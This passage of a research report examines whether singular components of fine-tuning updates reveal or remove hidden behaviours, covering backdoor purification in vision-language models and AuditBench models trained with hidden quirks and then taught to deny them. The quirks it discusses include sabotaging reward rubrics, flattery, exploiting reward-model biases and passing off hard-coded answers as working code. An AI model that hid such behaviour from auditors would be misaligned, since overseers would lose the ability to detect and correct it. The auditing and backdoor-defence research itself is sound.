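Taken at face value, the labels are good evidence that singular vectors reflect what a fine-tune taught, but no evidence that each vector holds a different lesson. Each model learned one subject, and most of its vectors got a label from that subject. That doesn't establish whether the vectors divide the subject into useful parts, such as kinds of flower.

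Language models show a similar pattern. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations that matched it most and the ten that matched it least. The word "multilingual" appeared in the summaries for 47–67% of directions, or an average of 9 to 13 of the 20 directions from each matrix. The mix of languages in the conversations may partly explain why so many directions shared this label.

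"Refusal" appeared for 67 directions in Llama and 61 in Qwen. Since the method reads about 60 matrices, these totals could reflect one refusal component per matrix, or several in some matrices and none in others.

Some labels led to correct predictions. The label "emoji" appeared for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen used emoji most often, as expected, but the large gap between OLMo and Llama could not be predicted from the labels.

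The number of directions for a subject is a poor guide to how much of the training data covered it. OLMo's data are public, and a sample suggested that 2–4% of its examples were political, yet no direction had a political label. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the examples and had three directions. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that data can be present without changing what a model does, and point out that OLMo solved only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems despite training on plenty of mathematics. An auditor could therefore take a missing label as a sign that the model learned little about a subject, but not as a sign that its developers left the subject out of the training data.

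### Detecting a behaviour without containing it

Suppose a trigger makes the update write (0.6, 0.8) into the activations, where the first coordinate is the component along a monitored direction u. In ordinary conversations, activity along u ranges from −0.5, when the model flatters the user, to 0.1. Each use of the trigger raises it to about 0.6, so the monitor detects every use. But deleting activity along u leaves the 0.8 component, which is 64% of the signal's squared length, and also removes the flattery.

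The match may not come from the component that u belongs to, because the monitor compares u with the whole activation, which includes everything earlier layers have added.

Experiments confirm that detecting a behaviour well and controlling it well do not always go together. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the activity along flagged directions to test whether models would recover knowledge they had been trained to forget. The Harry Potter model recovered the least, although the monitor had caught 91% of conversations on its subject. The model trained to forget hazardous knowledge regained 77% of its original performance on a biology test and 39% on a computer security test, although the monitor had caught only 36% of conversations.

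Editing the full weights of CLIP gave equally uneven results. Gentile and colleagues deleted singular components labelled with phrases about backgrounds, to stop the model from judging birds by their surroundings. Accuracy on the hardest group of pictures rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting the same number of random components lowered it slightly. They then deleted components labelled with phrases about violence or nudity, so that the model would return safe results for unsafe queries. The model's success rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries.Ifxing the safety problem apparently required deleting more of the relevant components than the researchers could find from the labels.

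In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what a direction contains. They fine-tuned models that answer questions about images, and planted backdoors that make the model write a fixed phrase when an image contains a trigger. They trained a clean model on the same task for comparison. The columns of V_b and V_c are the k strongest input directions of the backdoored and clean updates, and the singular values of V_bᵀV_c are the cosines of k angles between the spaces those columns span. An angle near 0° means the updates share a direction, and one near 90° means the backdoored update has a direction the clean one lacks.

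With k = 5, most angles were below 30°, but each of six kinds of backdoor had one angle above 70°. The singular values of the two updates were nearly identical, so they did not reveal the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues then set k to 10 and deleted the directions with angles above 50°. In their main captioning model, this removed three to seven directions, which made up 3–15% of the update's squared size. The backdoors' success rate on triggered pictures fell from 82–100% to zero, while the captions stayed about as good or improved. When they instead deleted the same number of directions at random from the ten, the backdoors still had average success rates of 37–71%, with large differences between draws.

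The odd directions were therefore necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient. When the researchers kept only those directions, the backdoor rarely worked, perhaps partly because so little of the update remained. But deleting the directions that best matched the clean update also stopped two of the six backdoors completely and a third backdoor almost completely, though it also made the captions worse. Those three backdoors evidently depended on directions that the model also used for its ordinary task.

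Each odd direction was also a mixture of the update's ten strongest input singular vectors, not a single singular vector, and only the comparison with a clean update determined the mixture. Several backdoors still worked when k was 3, so the first few vectors were not always enough. Eight training steps on 64 clean examples gave a good enough substitute for a fully trained clean update, so finding the directions required examples of the ordinary task but none of the backdoor.

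## Separating a hidden behaviour from its concealment

Yang and colleagues compared a backdoored update with a clean one to find the directions that the backdoor depended on. The auditing experiment that raised this report's question used no such comparison. Its researchers expected rank truncation alone to keep a model's hidden quirk and remove the concealment.

### How the models learned to hide a quirk

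*AuditBench* starts from the chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and gives it a fictional identity, PRISM-4. It combines two ways of teaching each of 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching concealment, which makes 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most answers. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another plants flaws in the scoring rules it writes for training other AI systems.

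In document training, the model is trained on 40,000 invented texts describing the behaviour and the evaluations of PRISM-4 that revealed it. In transcript training, it is trained on 3,000 conversations that show the assistant behaving this way but never name the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Both methods use rank-64 LoRA.

Many of the resulting models admitted their quirk when asked, so a second stage taught them not to. An automated interrogator collected confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, and another model rewrote them to remove the admission. The target model was then trained either to imitate the rewritten answers, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or to imitate them and also avoid the original confessions, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). The KTO models concealed their quirks better.

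The second stage trains a new adapter while the first stays frozen, and the finished model uses the sum of the two:

ΔW = Q + C

where Q is the quirk adapter and C the concealment adapter. The correct split is therefore known, which is rare. It isn't quite a split between quirk and concealment, though, because the data for C include about 1,000 demonstrations of the quirk, so that the model keeps the behaviour while learning to deny it.

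### The truncation test

The idea for the method came from the singular values of a smaller version of the model, based on Qwen 3 14B. This version had learned from documents to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers truncated every matrix in all 56 adapters to rank one and gave each resulting model 15 generic prompts inviting it to confess. One prompt asked the model to imagine a private confession box and name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. With its full adapter, the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers replied that it sometimes hedged too much. With the rank-one adapter, it said that it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas.

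GPT-5 read the 15 answers and made ten guesses at the quirk, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the whole experiment nine times and averaged the results.

| | Document-trained models | Transcript-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk identified after truncation | 85–98% | 18–38% |
| Stable ranks of the adapter matrices | heavily bunched at the low end | noticeably less bunched |
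| Confession rate before concealment training | 59% | 10.5% |

*AuditBench*'s own tests provide a baseline for these figures. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could converse freely with the intact model identified 40.2% of quirks in document-trained models with SFT concealment, and about a third in transcript-trained ones. Truncation therefore seems to have helped a great deal with document-trained models but hardly at all with transcript-trained ones.

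However, another of those tests did almost as well as truncation without changing the weights. The investigator had the model continue pieces of raw text, outside any conversation. This exposed 86.6% of the quirks in document-trained models after SFT concealment and 82.6% after KTO. It probably worked because these models had learned to write documents about PRISM-4, while the concealment training covered only conversations.

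The two sets of figures also come from different investigators, and GPT-5 may be better at guessing than Claude Haiku 4.5. A fairer baseline would come from giving the intact models the same 15 prompts and having GPT-5 read their answers.

One right guess in ten counts as a success, so false confessions are not penalised. They could well occur, because *AuditBench* reports that steering a model's activations towards honesty often made it admit to misalignment it did not have.

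Truncation worked best for behaviours that appear in many conversations, such as deferring to users, and worst for those that appear only in particular situations, such as the flawed scoring rules. Some failures may have had little to do with singular components, because training may have barely installed the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the Qwen versions on prompts meant to trigger their quirks. Only seven showed the quirk in more than half of their answers and at least 20 percentage points more often than the untrained model.

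### A model with 52 biases

The researchers also tried a model that had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. One was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, even in a phrase like "15.0 push-ups".

The investigator identified none of the biases at rank one and three at rank two. At rank three it again identified three; it still had only ten guesses, so it could have identified at most ten. It also began to suspect that reward models were behind the quirks.

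The adapter's stable ranks were much higher than in *AuditBench*, and the researchers concluded that the biases might be spread over more components. That may be right, but truncation also leaves very little of an update with a high stable rank, so the truncated model might reveal nothing regardless of where the biases were stored.

The rise from zero to three correct guesses also fits poorly with the hypothesis that the weaker components hold the concealment. *AuditBench* reports that this model was also trained to conceal its objective. Under that hypothesis, adding the second component should have made it more secretive, or at least no less so. But three correct guesses are too few to refute the hypothesis. Some of the ten guesses might match one of the 52 biases by luck, and only the same test on the base model would show how many.

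### Three explanations

The researchers' own explanation is true separation, which they describe as consistent with their results but unverified. Training length is a simple reason why it could be true for document-trained models. At eight examples per step, the documents give about 5,000 training steps and the transcripts about 750. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues repeated both stages of document training for four of the quirks in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (October 2026). They used about 2,800 examples for KTO concealment and 4,100 for SFT, or roughly 350 and 520 steps at the same batch size.

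So Q probably had at least ten times as many steps as C in the document-trained models, but only about 1.5 to 2 times as many in the transcript-trained ones. If Q is much larger than C and points in different directions, the quirk will come first in the SVD of their sum, as flattery did when the directions were orthogonal and the strengths were 3 and 1.

Much of any such separation would come from how the models were trained. The quirk and the concealment were trained in separate stages, and C started from a fresh random matrix, which by itself makes its input directions nearly orthogonal to Q's. Neither condition would hold for a model that learned both behaviours from one mixed dataset. Even clear proof of separation here would therefore be weak evidence about how gradient descent stores two behaviours learned in a single run.

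A second explanation is that the concealment breaks whenever the update gets smaller. Truncating the update to its top singular component reduces its Frobenius norm from ‖ΔW‖ to σ₁, which multiplies it by 1/√(stable rank). For stable ranks between 1 and 2, this factor is between 1 and 0.71.

A modest reduction in the update's strength could be enough to make the model disclose its quirk. Suppose the base model's tendency to answer such questions openly is 0.9, the full update lowers it by 1, and the model discloses its quirk whenever the total is above zero. At full strength the total is −0.1, so the model does not disclose the quirk. At 80% strength the total is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the model discloses it, and the quirk is still at 80% strength. This calculation does not require the quirk and the concealment to be in different components.

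The success of raw text shows that the concealment is at least narrow, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives further evidence that it is easy to get around. With an extra adapter trained to make models report what they have learned, 50 of the 56 models stated their quirk at least some of the time. The adapter adds to the update without removing any of it, so a model can disclose its quirk with every component of its concealment still in place.

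The third explanation is self-knowledge, since a model can confess only to behaviour it can describe, and training on documents teaches it that description. This would explain the gap between the two groups but not why truncation helps document-trained models at all, so it has to be combined with one of the other two explanations.

The confession rates before concealment training suggest an upper limit on what truncation could achieve. If every transcript-trained model confessed independently on 10.5% of prompts, 15 prompts would produce at least one confession 81% of the time. But most of these models did not confess reliably even before they learned concealment. If the confessions all came from three of the 14 behaviours, perfectly removing the concealment would expose only those three, or 21%, plus any quirks visible in the answers themselves. The observed 18–38% might then be close to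 the maximum.

The results with the introspection adapter complicate this account. All but six of the 56 models output a description of their quirk at least once, including at least 22 of the 28 that are transcript-trained. The transcript-trained models evidently contain usable information about their behaviour, even if it rarely appears in their outputs unprompted.

A model can also learn about a quirk without showing it as strongly. Nutter and colleagues trained a Qwen model on the documents about flattering Anthropic's researchers, with a tag at the start of each document. The model scored 12.4 out of 100 for showing the quirk, compared with 40.5 for a model trained without tags. Yet when Nutter and colleagues began its answer with words that invited an admission, it admitted the quirk 65.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the model trained without tags. If a truncated model confesses,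 the top component may therefore hold the description of the quirk while the behaviour is stored elsewhere.

### Controls that would tell them apart

The most informative control is also the easiest to run. It scales each full update matrix by σ₁/‖ΔW‖ instead of truncating it, so the matrix has the same norm as its truncated version but keeps all its components in proportion. If the scaled models disclose their quirks as often as the truncated ones, truncation has not separated the quirks from their concealment.

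A sharper test keeps the size of the update fixed and changes the mixture of components. In a matrix with a stable rank of 1.5, the weaker components together have half the squared size of the top one. Scaling the top component to 71% of its strength and leaving the others unchanged therefore gives a matrix the same size as one truncated to the top component, but with relatively more of whatever the weaker components hold.

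If the separation is real, adding only the discarded components to the base model should produce no quirk. This test cannot show that those components store the concealment, because a model without a quirk has nothing to conceal. That could be tested by adding them to the model saved after the first training stage and checking whether its confession rate falls.

Testing random components of the same size would show how many quirks GPT-5 can guess from ordinary answers. Adding a rank-one matrix with random directions and strength σ₁ should leave the base model almost unchanged, since the matrix's input direction is nearly orthogonal to most activations. GPT-5's success rate may well be above zero even so. Nutter and colleagues found that a Llama model not trained to pass off hard-coded answers as working programs already scored 47 out of 100 on their checklist for that quirk.

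Comparison with the first-stage update needs no conversations at all. Since ΔW = Q + C, the strength of the top component splits exactly into

σ₁ = u₁ᵀQv₁ + u₁ᵀCv₁

In the example with behaviours 60° apart, flattery contributes 1.87 of the top component's strength of 2.37, and refusal contributes the other 0.50. Repeating this calculation for every matrix of every model would show how much of each component came from each stage. It can't show what the model learned in either stage, so it complements the behavioural tests.

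| Test | If the top component holds only the quirk | If any shrinking breaks the concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole update scaled down | Concealment holds | Disclosure about as frequent as after truncation |
| Same size, with a weaker top component | Concealment at least as strong as before | Disclosure about as frequent as after truncation |
| Discarded components added to the first-stage model | Confessions fall sharply | No clear prediction |
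| Share of σ₁ that comes from Q | Close to 100% | Could be anything |

Two other tests would address self-knowledge. The first would give the same 15 prompts to the transcript-trained models as they were before concealment training. If GPT-5 identified only 18–38% of their quirks too, truncation could hardly have been expected to do better. The second would put the truncated models in situations that trigger the quirk, without asking about it. If they still behaved as trained, the top component would have kept the behaviour even though the models did not confess to it.

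### What the October 2026 replication adds

Nutter and colleagues instead investigated whether document training does less damage when it takes place before a model learns to chat, with the update then added to the finished chat model. They compared this with the original method of training the chat model itself. They did not truncate the updates and tested the concealed models only at full strength, so they did not run the controls above. They do report how strongly each model showed its quirk before and after concealment training, a comparison that tests the assumption that the second stage teaches only concealment.

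The table gives their scores for the models trained in the original way. A judge model checked answers to 200 prompts against a six-point checklist, and a score of 100 means every answer met every point.

| Model and quirk | Untrained | After documents | After KTO concealment | After SFT concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, animal welfare | 29 | 87 | 78 | 85 |
| Llama, flattering Anthropic's researchers | 1 | 82 | 30 | 86 |
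| Llama, hard-coded answers | 47 | 72 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama, self-promotion | 32 | 58 | 66 | 72 |
| Qwen, animal welfare | 34 | 77 | 59 | 80 |
| Qwen, flattering Anthropic's researchers | 0 | 38 | 27 | 69 |
| Qwen, hard-coded answers | 35 | 68 | 68 | 77 |
| Qwen, self-promotion | 29 | 61 | 51 | 75 |

SFT concealment strengthened the quirk in seven of the eight cases, presumably because of the demonstrations in its data. KTO had mixed effects, and in one Llama model it removed more than half of the behaviour. The concealment adapter therefore changes the quirk itself as well as how readily the model admits it. The truncation method was inspired by the singular values of one quirk, flattering Anthropic's researchers. In the Qwen model with that quirk, SFT concealment raised the score from 38 to 69. Removing C completely by truncation would make such a model more likely to admit its quirk but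 also much less likely to show it.

This is even clearer in the models given a transferred document update. In Llama, that update alone produced a score of only 17 for flattering Anthropic's researchers. Concealment training raised the score to 62 with KTO and 80 with SFT, so in these models the second stage taught most of the behaviour it was meant to hide.

SFT concealment also seems to undo part of what the documents taught. Nutter and colleagues measured how far the models believed that things invented for the documents were real. In Qwen, document training raised this belief from 25% to 95%. It stayed at 96% after KTO but fell to 41% after SFT. Part of the fall reflects a general drop in the model's tendency to call things real, since belief in real people and places also fell, from 90% to 74%. The rest suggests that C partly counteracts Q. Where C subtracts from Q along the same directions,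 ΔW contains only the difference, so selecting singular components cannot recover the part of Q that was cancelled.

A separate experiment in the replication supports using the scaling control. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter for the base model on bad medical advice, then added it to the chat model. It caused broad misalignment in 0.13% of answers at normal strength and 15.8% at three times that strength. The directions were the same, so the strength of an update alone can determine whether a behaviour appears. Nobody has yet made the same measurement on a concealed model with its update scaled down. The published scripts train both adapters, so anyone who runs them could also calculate how much of each top component comes from the quirk stage.
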